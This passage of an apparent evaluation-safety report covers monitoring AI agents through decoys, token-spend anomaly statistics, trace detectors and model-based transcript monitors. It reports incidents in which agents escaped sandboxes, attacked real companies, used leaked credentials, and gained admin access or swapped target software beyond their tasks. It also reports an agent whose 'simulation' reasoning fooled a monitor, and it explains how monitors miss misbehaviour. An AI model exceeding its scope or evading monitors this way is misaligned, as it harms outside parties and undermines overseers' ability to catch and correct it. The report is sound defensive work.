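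In another test with several agents at once, a legitimate agent also used the decoy. It had the correct key in its instructions but instead used the one that appeared to have leaked. Of the two other legitimate agents in these tests that ran on a language model, one saw the decoy and left it alone, and the other ran out of time. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and larger models may behave differently, but evaluators can't assume that only misbehaving agents will use a decoy.

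A decoy inside a hacking exercise would raise false alarms, because collecting passwords is often part of the task. Decoys belong in places no run should reach, such as the host machine, the cloud account or the store of real secrets. The agents that read OpenAI's stored secrets on July 19 might well have tried a decoy placed among those secrets. OpenAI now plans to add tripwires of this kind, along with more sensors on its host machines. An evaluator could also plant a fake flag beside the grading files, so that an agent that submitted it would reveal that it had looked there.

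### When the task is to break in

In a hacking exercise, some of Bühler and colleagues' rules would go off during many successful runs. The evaluator can reduce the problem by using different rules for each machine:

| Event | On the exercise's target | In the agent's sandbox | On the host or a shared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining root access | often the goal | depends on the task | alert |
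| Reading stored passwords | often part of the solution | check against the task's files | alert |
| Creating an account | sometimes part of the solution | unusual | alert |
| Installing software | sometimes part of the solution | normal | alert |

The last column needs exceptions for planned maintenance but not for exploits. Software installation is harder inside the sandbox, because installers often start compilers, change system files and run as root. Evaluators can install the packages they expect the agent to need before monitoring begins, as Bühler and colleagues did. For anything the agent installs later, the process tree shows whether an unusual action came from an installer, although a malicious package's actions would also appear under the installer.

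A monitor can also act before a command runs. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This decision comes before the command's effects are known. A kernel sensor records those effects but may be too late to prevent them, so using both makes sense when a single command could do serious harm.

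Separate rules for each machine can still miss cheating if only the target has good telemetry. In July, an OpenAI agent replaced a stored copy of a target's software with a version that would run the agent's commands. OpenAI found no evidence that any target used the altered copy. If a target had, its process tree could have looked much like that of a successful exploit. The evidence of the swap was in Artifactory, where the stored copy no longer matched the original.

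## What can token spend and tool-call patterns show?

Counts of tokens and tool calls are the easiest signals to collect, and the harness can keep them throughout a run. A sudden change in these counts is often an early sign of trouble, but the counts seldom show what is wrong, because an agent can use tokens in much the same way on a hard task as on a broken one.

### Cheap counts

| Count | What a high value may mean | What can look the same |
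|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour | a loop, or a tool that returns far too much text | a hard task, or a long history that the model rereads |
| Cost | an agent that writes a lot or starts helper agents | a change in prices, or in how much text the provider stores for reuse |
| Elapsed time | a command that never finishes | a slow provider, or a long calculation |
| Repeated calls | a loop | waiting for a job to finish |
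| Error rate | a broken tool or an impossible task | ordinary trial and error, especially in a hacking exercise |
| Context resets | an agent that may have lost track of earlier work | a task with long outputs |

Tokens per call rise as a healthy run gets longer, because the harness resends the earlier conversation to the model at every step. It therefore makes sense to compare a run's tenth hour with the tenth hour of other runs, or to count only text that is new to the model. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair tasks and found that most of the cost came from input rather than output. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they examined more closely, text the model had already processed was the largest expense at every stage of the work, even though each reread token cost about an eightieth as much as a newly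 written one.

A context reset happens when the conversation outgrows what the model can read at once, and the harness drops or summarises the older part. An agent could lose an instruction about its scope this way. But many resets happen simply because one step has a large input. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data, reports 24 resets across 267 transcripts. All but two came from the same step of the process, where the model's input reached about 115,000 tokens, compared with less than 40,000 elsewhere.

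Errors deserve attention even when they use few tokens. OpenAI found that its agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings during training when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. One agent had to give a social-media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent explored the machine until it gained administrator access, then changed the time. A burst of failed calls may come before behaviour like this, although most attempts in a hacking exercise fail anyway.

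Agents often don't act on signs that a run is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A scan of one public set of failures also found that 45% had ended with a crash caused by the model provider's content filter. The harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. An evaluator who looked only at the answer would count this as the model's mistake, but a count of errors at the model interface would show the crash.

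### Telling a loop from hard work

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call that the agent has made before, with the same arguments and the same result. In one example, an agent has to count groups of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times but never marks the one it finds as visited, so every search returns the same coordinates. A repeated call with a new result doesn't count as a loop, so the definition usually separates a stuck agent from one that is checking on a job's progress.

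The rule would still count an agent that keeps getting the reply "still running" as looping, even if waiting is the right thing to do. It would also miss a stuck agent if each reply included the current time.

A simpler check compares tool calls without looking at their results. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short code, then looks for repeated codes among the last 20 calls. This catches loops within three repetitions. The developers added the check because agents kept trying to read the same non-existent file, and the existing step limits were much slower to take effect.

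The response to a loop can also be simple. When the system in *RADAgent* detects a repeated call, it tells the agent to stop and write a summary. This happened 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. The other two loops continued until they reached a limit on calls.

Sometimes the loop is in the harness. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that might never end. The scanner flagged 74, and reviewers confirmed 68, all of which lacked a firm limit on the repeated step. In one, the program kept requesting a plan from the model until it received one it could read, and discarded the error after each failure. Evaluators can run a scan like this before an evaluation, though the study's figures don't show how many loops the scanner missed.

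Near-repeats are a much weaker signal than exact ones. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often, which suggests wasted effort. But several of the more expensive models repeated about half of their file actions even on tasks that all eight models solved. A limit on repeated file views would therefore flag some models constantly.

High token spending is some evidence that a task is impossible, but how much depends on the model. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that no model solved. Models generally spent more on the unsolved tasks, probably because they can't reliably recognise when to give up. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for two GPT-5 models and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. A measure of progress, such as the number of tests passed or machines reached, would help more.

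### How unusual is a run?

An evaluator can use a robust z-score to decide whether a run's token use is unusual. The score depends on the median token use of comparable runs and on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of each run's distance from the first median.

score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 scales the score so that, if the values follow a bell curve, it is approximately the number of standard deviations from the centre.

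Here is an example with invented figures. Seven comparable runs used 310,000, 340,000, 370,000, 400,000, 430,000, 460,000 and 490,000 tokens an hour. The median is 400,000 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 60,000. A new run uses 900,000 tokens an hour, so its modified z-score is 0.6745 × 500,000 / 60,000, or about 5.6. This is above an alert threshold of 3.5, so the evaluator would look at the run.

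An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would also flag it. The robust version works better when the baseline contains a bad run. Suppose an eighth run had been stuck in a loop and used 4 million tokens an hour. The mean would rise to 850,000 and the standard deviation to about 1.3 million, so the new run's ordinary z-score would be only 0.04. Its robust score would still be about 5.5.

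Real spending may vary more than in this example. According to Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs by the same model on the same task cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and found that the most expensive run typically read about 2.5 times as many tokens as the cheapest. These are totals for whole runs, and hourly rates may vary less. But if the MAD in the example were 120,000 instead of 60,000, the run at 900,000 would score 2.8 and would not be flagged.

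Cloud customers often use cruder rules. AWS's guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud, *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, suggests alerts when token use reaches five times the session average or when tool calls reach three times their normal rate. The first rule would not flag the run in the example, which used 2.25 times the median. AWS also recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. If harmless values follow a bell curve, about one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean. With hourly checks, 1,000 harmless runs of 20 hours each would therefore produce around 450 warnings.

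AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data before setting any threshold. That is reasonable for a company whose agents do the same job every day. An evaluator who receives a new model may have only a few days, and there is no good substitute for earlier runs:

- **Expert estimates of difficulty** predict spending only weakly. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task in the group rated at over an hour. AISI found a clearer link with human working time, but across tasks that ranged from an hour's work to a week's.
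- **The model's own forecast** is also poor. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated how much it would need.
- **Runs of an earlier version of the task** can mislead if the instructions have changed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) rewrote detailed software tasks as plain descriptions of the problem. Agents then spent 29.7% more tokens, and spending rose on every task measured.

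The score should also flag runs that solve a task with far fewer tokens than usual, because the agent may have found the answer instead of working it out. The agent may also have used a good approach, which probably explains the fast successes on Zero Energy, so a low score justifies reading the run but not rejecting it.

### Small rises that last

A single threshold misses a small but persistent rise. For example, an agent that regularly checked a message board while working on its task might use somewhat more tokens than usual every hour without ever crossing the threshold.

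A cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over time. Each hour, the monitor subtracts an allowance for normal variation from the robust score and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and sends an alert if the total passes a limit.

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − allowance)

The table continues the invented example. It uses the same median and MAD, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. After two ordinary hours, the run's spending rises by about a third.

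| Hour | Tokens | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380,000 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 430,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 520,000 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 560,000 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 490,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 540,000 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 510,000 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 550,000 | 1.7 | 5.7 (alert) |

No hour comes close to the single threshold of 3.5, but the cumulative test raises an alert in the sixth hour of the rise.

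A fair comparison requires both tests to have the same false-alarm rate. If hourly scores are independent and follow a bell curve, this cumulative test raises a false alarm about once every 930 hours. A single threshold of about 3.1 would have the same false-alarm rate, but would take 19 hours on average to detect a rise of this size, compared with about six for the cumulative test. Both tests detect a sudden jump, such as the run at 900,000 tokens an hour, equally fast, and the single threshold is simpler.

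Hourly token counts are not independent, because a compile-and-test phase may raise them for several hours and the growing conversation raises them throughout a run. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing for a change in what one would expect from the model's past behaviour, rather than a change from a fixed average. Comparing each hour with the same hour of other runs is a rough way to do this. Without such a correction, a cumulative test on total tokens would eventually raise an alert on almost any long run.

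### Some tasks are riskier than others

OpenAI's data on ExploitGym suggest that the task itself can be a better warning sign than a run's token count. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unsanctioned message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

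Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, which sets how many tokens an agent may spend on reasoning. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually participate.

These two findings overlap. An agent can't succeed at an impossible task, so it tends to keep working until its budget runs out. A longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board. The data therefore don't establish that an hour of high-effort work is riskier than an hour of low-effort work. They also come from a single benchmark and mostly from one research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Some of the 198 "never solved" tasks may have been possible but too hard for the models OpenAI had tried.

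Still, the difference between the two groups is large enough to justify scoring the risk of each task as well as each run. The task score is available before the run starts, so it has no detection lag. It also helps when so many runs of a task go wrong that misbehaviour looks normal in the baseline, because a solve rate of zero would still stand out.

A task score also affects how likely an alert is to be real, because a detector's precision depends on how common bad runs are. Suppose that 1% of all runs misbehave, that evaluators run every task equally often, and that misbehaviour is split between unsolved and other tasks in the same proportion as the discussion on the board. Then about 4.2% of runs on unsolved tasks would be bad, compared with 0.09% of runs on other tasks. If a detector catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 81% of its alerts on unsolved tasks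 would be real, but only 8% of those on other tasks. An evaluator could reasonably stop a run after an alert on an unsolved task, but ask for a second check after an alert on any other task.

A better approach than removing all the unsolved tasks is to confirm that each has a working solution, correct or drop those that fail this check, and watch the rest closely. Removing them all would be simpler, but it would also discard the tasks most likely to show what a stronger model can do. The solved tasks need monitoring too, since they made up the other 7% of those discussed.

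### Detectors of unusual tool-call sequences

Other detectors examine which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what content. They resemble older methods that learn a program's normal sequence of system calls, but a tool call carries more meaning than a system call. Sending an email may be normal after the agent writes a report but suspicious after it reads a password.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) detects abnormal traces from the order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions under which they occur. The team built two simulated office agents, one that directed patients to the right clinic and one that handled purchase requests. For each agent, they collected 1,300 normal traces and created 300 abnormal ones by changing the user's request or a tool's reply. The detector learns which tools normally come before others and divides each trace into short units. A language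 model then summarises when each unit should occur, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new trace if its order is unfamiliar or its conditions don't match.

The method also caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the order of steps in a technology company's agent for finding software flaws. One attack moved the final report ahead of the runtime check. This agent always followed roughly the same five stages, which suits the method well, but an agent in a hacking exercise has no such fixed order.

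*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to judge whether a run is normal and identify the first bad step. The researchers took about 32,000 successful runs from an existing collection and paired each with a faulty copy. To make the copy, they changed one step, then had another language model write the rest of the run to fit the mistake. The faults included loops, wrong tool arguments and a failure to stop when a task was impossible or already finished. After training on these pairs, the model located the first bad step correctly in 54% of cases, compared with 6% without the extra training.

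*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small neural network designed to detect anomalies quickly, trained on 5,752 normal sequences of steps. The network treats a sequence as a possible anomaly if the sequence fits the task poorly or if the network can't accurately reconstruct it from a compressed version. For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into normal sequences, such as closing a music app in the middle of a request for music charts. Each check took about 32 milliseconds, at least 17 times faster than the language models Advani tested as judges.

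*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested which information a detector needs, using two public collections of normal and attacked sessions, RAS-Eval and ATBench. In RAS-Eval, the attacker had changed a tool's input, output, or both. A detector that used only the tool names, the length of each reply, and a code for the arguments had an AUC of 64% on RAS-Eval, where guessing would score 50%. With the text of the arguments and replies, a neural network reached 92%, and a standard method based on decision trees reached 97.5%. The RAS-Eval and ATBench results in the table are from the tree method.

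| Detector and test | Bad cases caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | 96% | about 3% (implied) |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 93% | about 7% (implied) |
| TrajAD | 82% | about 17% (implied) |
| Trajectory Guard, inserted steps | 91% | about 5% (implied) |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 64% | 27% |

Only Zavrak reports false-positive rates. The other rates are estimates based on the published precision, the share of bad cases caught and the mix of cases in each test. All the rates are too high for an alarm on rare events. *TrajAD* is meant to check a run at regular intervals. With a 17% false-positive rate per check, a harmless run would have about an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks if the errors were independent.

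Zavrak's study also found a flaw in how researchers test such detectors. When the training and test data included the same tasks, the AUC of the detector that didn't use text rose from 64% to 90%, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task rather than how to recognise an attack.

### Do these results apply to runs that last days?

The traces in these tests are very short compared with a run that lasts a day or more, which can easily contain thousands of steps. Normal traces in the *TraceAegis* tests average about five calls for the clinic and nine for purchasing, and ATBench sessions have a median of two or three. Even *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which focuses on long runs, uses runs that average between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the benchmark, with a maximum of 200.

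Some of these methods perform worse on longer traces. *Trajectory Guard*'s F1 score, which combines precision with the share of bad cases caught, was 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps and 0.87 on those with 11 or more. Advani attributes the decline to the network's compressed summary, which has a fixed size however long the sequence is. Simpler detectors that average all the steps have a similar weakness, because one bad call makes up 10% of the average in a ten-call trace but only 0.02% in a trace of 5,000 calls. Zavrak's method partly relies on such averages, and it uses only the first 512 characters of each text, so it could miss a problem later in a long output. It also produces a result only after the session has ended, so it can't be used to stop a problem during the run.

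A longer run can also make detection easier. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a detector on agents working with real tools. With the same limit on false alarms, it caught 57% of failures by a Qwen model and 38% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the gap arose because Qwen's runs continued longer after the problem began, for a median of eight steps compared with Gemini's four. Among runs with similar amounts of time left, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

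The artificial anomalies are a more serious problem than the short traces. In the *TrajAD* data, a language model wrote everything after the planted mistake, while the normal runs came from the original collection. A detector could do well by detecting that change of source instead of the mistake. *TrajAD* detected faults almost as well in a task type left out of its training, but the same procedure created those faults. RAS-Eval has a similar weakness, because all its attacks involve one model while its normal sessions come from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may partly recognise that model's style.

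Advani also tested *Trajectory Guard* on two collections that weren't made for it, and it caught 86% of bad cases in one and 92% in the other. But neither test included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Detectors do less well in tests on mistakes that agents make on their own. In *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), agents solved simulated escape rooms in which every step had a known correct answer, so software could label each wrong action. The researchers tried 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong. The best detector trained on labelled mistakes had an AUC of 88%. The best one trained only on normal actions reached 70%, and language models that had seen no examples reached between 54% and 60%. Evaluators have very few labelled incidents, so they should probably expect results closer to the lower figures.

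The detectors in *MAADBench* were weakest at catching the mistakes that matter most in a long run. Choosing which puzzle to solve next requires planning across the whole room, and the average AUC for mistakes in this choice was 51%, which is close to guessing. Detectors were also slightly more likely to miss the first mistake in a chain. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety monitoring for long runs, describes the related difficulty that evidence may appear late, in only a few places, or across several steps that each look harmless.

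The bad cases in these tests are attacks on an agent, planted faults or honest mistakes. None of the tests covers the behaviour that caused the incidents of 2026. An agent that decides to leave its scope to finish its task may make competent calls, each following sensibly from the one before. The published results therefore don't support using these detectors as the main alarm for runs that last days.

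They may still work for narrower jobs, such as checking the parts of an evaluation that follow a fixed order. These parts, which include setting up the sandbox, submitting an answer and grading it, are much closer to the office routines in the *TraceAegis* tests. A step out of order there, such as an agent reading the grader's files before submitting an answer, would be easy to define and worth an alert.

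## What does having a model read the transcript add?

Someone reading a transcript could notice things that a detector of unusual tool-call sequences misses, such as an agent's decision to attack a machine outside the exercise. Evaluators now use other language models to do much of this reading.

### How a model-based monitor works

A model-based monitor is a language model instructed to look for particular problems in another model's run. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), it is now common for such a monitor to review an agent's tool calls and their outputs, its chain of thought, or both.

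The monitor also needs the evaluation's scope, because logging in with a found password may be the intended solution on one machine and a break-in on another. Anthropic advises evaluators to give the monitor the scope along with the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity.

A live monitor usually checks one proposed action at a time. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs, unless an explicit rule already allows the call. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. An offline monitor reads the transcript later, so it can consider the whole run but can no longer block any of the agent's actions.

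Whole runs are often too long for a model to read at once. If a run has 5,000 tool calls, and each call with its reasoning and result takes up 1,000 tokens, the transcript has 5 million tokens. A monitor that can read 250,000 tokens at a time would need it split into at least 20 pieces. Each piece has to include the task and scope, and the pieces should overlap so that an event on a boundary appears whole in one of them. As with checks on single tool calls, more pieces mean more chances of a false alarm.

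Splitting can also separate related events. For example, an agent might find a password in the third piece and misuse it in the seventeenth. The monitor can carry a summary forward from piece to piece, but the summary may omit a detail that matters only later. Alternatively, the monitor can collect suspicious passages from every piece and judge them together. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* tested a version of this in which a cheaper model extracted passages and a stronger model evaluated them. This did much better than the cheaper model alone. The added cost was modest because the stronger model had far less to read.

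The monitor's report is more useful to a reviewer if it gives a score, the number of the suspicious action, the rule the action seems to break, and a quotation from the transcript, rather than only a yes or no. Ordinary software can then check that the quotation appears in the transcript and catch invented or altered quotations before a reviewer spends time on them.

### Filtering 481 million transcripts

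Even a cheap model is too expensive to run on every transcript, so Anthropic's wider search for incidents after the discovery of the January case had two stages. The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many non-cyber evaluations, training environments, and the logs of helper agents. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that remained.

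At a hypothetical $1 per transcript, having a model read all of them would cost $481 million, while the second stage would cost $9.2 million. The first stage adds little to the cost because searching text for addresses takes little compute.

However, the second stage can't recover transcripts that the first stage discards. If the filter forwards 90% of bad transcripts and the reader flags 90% of those, the scan finds 81% overall, and a perfect reader would raise that only to 90%. The filter should therefore be loose, as Anthropic's was.

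Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test of the scan. A scan that could recognise only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like before it ran the scan, and all four came from exercises built by the same company.

As a further check, people can read a random sample of the transcripts that the scan did not flag. This works well for finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If people read 300 unflagged transcripts and found nothing, up to 1% of all unflagged transcripts could still be bad, at 95% confidence. In Anthropic's scan, 1% would be 4.7 million transcripts.

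AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for cheating in evaluations to reduce its false positives. It then estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds, which is sensible because the examples people find are probably the more obvious ones.

Anthropic's July search missed the January incident because it was agentic, meaning that a model decided where to look, whereas a scan applies the same check to every file. A model that was better at reading transcripts would not have helped if it never received the relevant files. Evaluators can guard against this by comparing the list of transcripts the monitor has read with the harness's list of runs.

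### Reading 1,300 transcripts closely

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had far fewer transcripts than Anthropic, but their question was harder than Anthropic's, which was whether any run had broken into a real system. They wanted to know what the agents had done together and why, so they had to follow conversations across runs. Besides the transcripts, they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

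They spent roughly $400,000 in free API credits, or about $300 per transcript, although that total also covered the messages and other experiments. At that price, the second stage of Anthropic's scan would have cost nearly $3 billion, so a close reading is affordable only after something else has narrowed the search.

Despite the expense, the AI agents that did much of the reading did not give reliable answers. One classifier, which sorted the messages by purpose, was particularly bad at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories in their results. This was reasonable for a chart, but an evaluator might need to treat the two very differently.

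The agents' own vocabulary caused some of the difficulty. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a large project. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time would be even less likely to work this out.

For some questions, a small random sample was enough. One agent had become a coordinator that handed out work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. The true share of runs that received such work is probably between about 17% and 48%. This range is wide, but it tells readers how uncertain the estimate is, which they can't know for an AI analyst whose error rate hasn't been tested.

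### Would these monitors have caught Anthropic's incidents?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The table shows the percentage of the agent's actions or turns that each monitor would have flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors | caught | caught | caught |
| Cyber classifiers | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
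| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | about 1% | caught | about 50% |

Anthropic says the blocking monitors catch these behaviours "reliably", but it built them after the incidents to detect sandbox escapes and unexpected internet access. The other monitors had different purposes, so their results are a fairer guide to how a monitor handles a problem it wasn't designed to detect.

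The cyber classifiers have the best results among these but would be the least useful in an evaluation. They are built to stop customers from using Claude for hacking. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Even when given only the agent's actions, they flagged many turns from before the agent reached the internet. They would therefore have stopped the harmless runs of the same exercises too. OpenAI similarly says its own production safeguards would have flagged its agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Attacking software was the assigned task in ExploitGym, so such an alert would not have separated the agents that attacked Hugging Face from the rest.

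The auto-mode classifier had the opposite problem with the internal research model. It let 93% of the agent's actions through because its instructions told it not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and this run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. A monitor needs such an exception to be usable in hacking exercises, but a list of the machines in scope would allow a narrower one.

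In the other two incidents, the classifier would probably have prevented much of the harm. When Anthropic restarted the runs from a blocked action, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do. An unattended evaluation has no user to answer, so the harness would have to end the run.

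The most informative case is the offline monitor, which is Claude Opus 4.8 instructed to look mainly for sabotage, followed by a second-stage filter. In the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the agent's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the prompts, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

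Anthropic counts the 1% flag rate as a probable miss, although it would produce 20 flags in a run of 2,000 actions. Whether 20 flags warrant a response depends on how many a harmless run of that length produces. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the worst of Anthropic's incidents would have had the same flag rate as an average harmless run.

The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident had access to the agent's reasoning, but removing the reasoning is not a general solution. In the internal research model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the agent noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, possibly because they did not make the harm clear. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions would probably have missed this incident.

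Running the monitor both ways and investigating an alarm from either version would have caught all three incidents, though three are too few to show how well this would work in general. It would cost up to twice as much, and the false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests why a monitor can do better with less context. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the earlier transcript and its hours of argument for the wrong conclusion. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. An evaluator could include a few such isolated checks in a monitor, each with a narrow question, such as whether a page appears to come from the real internet. A record of connections to public addresses would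 be stronger evidence than these checks, because the agent did not write it.

### What tests after the event can show

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The real alert came on July 19, so the page would have arrived at least nine days sooner. The system checks agents' reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for problems such as cheating, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI also ran preliminary tests of a separate tool that reviews calls needing extra permissions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

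A replay like this is useful because it can show that the transcript contained the necessary evidence and that a model could recognise it, which was not guaranteed. The offline monitor's failure on the Mythos 5 run is even more useful, since it exposed a weakness that Anthropic can now work on.

But a replay of known incidents, like any test without normal runs, can't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. To measure that, an evaluator has to apply the same monitor, with the same threshold, to many harmless runs of the same exercises. If the designers had already studied an incident, catching it in a replay shows only that they have dealt with that incident and perhaps similar ones, and the next incident may look different.

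A replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. After the port-sweep alert on June 27, OpenAI's responders let the run continue. An alert on July 9 would have prevented the breach only if someone had taken it more seriously than the June one.

Both companies could have gained much of the benefit they describe by using their existing monitors more widely. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but paid less attention to research workloads, where the incident happened. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If such a sample covers 5% of runs, it has a 95% chance of missing a single bad run, and about an 81% chance of missing all four of the separate runs that attacked the same company in one incident.

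### Can the written reasoning be trusted?

Reading an agent's reasoning helps because agents often write down what they intend before they do it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Investigators can also use saved reasoning to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. After the July incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on. The tool calls alone would have shown the commands, but often not whether the agent knew it was out of bounds.

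In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI recommended monitoring models' reasoning alongside other methods. They warned that this would miss some misbehaviour and that the ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile.

Models don't write down everything that affects their actions, and what they do write can be wrong. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 raised the possibility in only 1% of its reasoning passages that it was attacking an unrelated organisation, and its transcript contained no question about whether it had permission. A monitor that relied on the agent expressing doubt would have had very little evidence to use. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning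 is the main clue.

People can also be misled by what a model says it believes. In its first report, Anthropic said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs. By then it had restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

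If an agent writes that it is about to attack a real company, that is a good reason to stop the run, but a claim that everything is simulated is only a weak reason to let it continue. Evaluators can therefore instruct a monitor to treat admissions as evidence and excuses as claims to check.

### Why reasoning may help less in future

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two properties that should make a model harder to monitor. The first is how well it can solve problems without writing out any reasoning. A model that can plan several steps ahead this way may leave a transcript that shows its actions but not its plan. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to. A model with more control could leave out what a monitor looks for.

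Base models that predicted text better were also better at reasoning without writing anything down, and some changes in model design improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI calls controllability and the ability to reason without writing imperfect proxies, but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

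OpenAI was more optimistic in March 2026, when its earlier study found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and became worse at it with more training after the initial stage. The November result on reinforcement learning suggests the opposite. The studies may have measured different things, but an evaluator testing new models should give more weight to the November result.

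Its conclusion also agrees with a measurement on a current model. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

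Developers can't easily avoid part of this trend. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that a base model's skill at predicting text is strongly correlated with what its finished versions can do without written reasoning. Developers try to improve this skill because it makes models more capable in general, but doing so also makes the models harder to monitor. According to the same post, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought.

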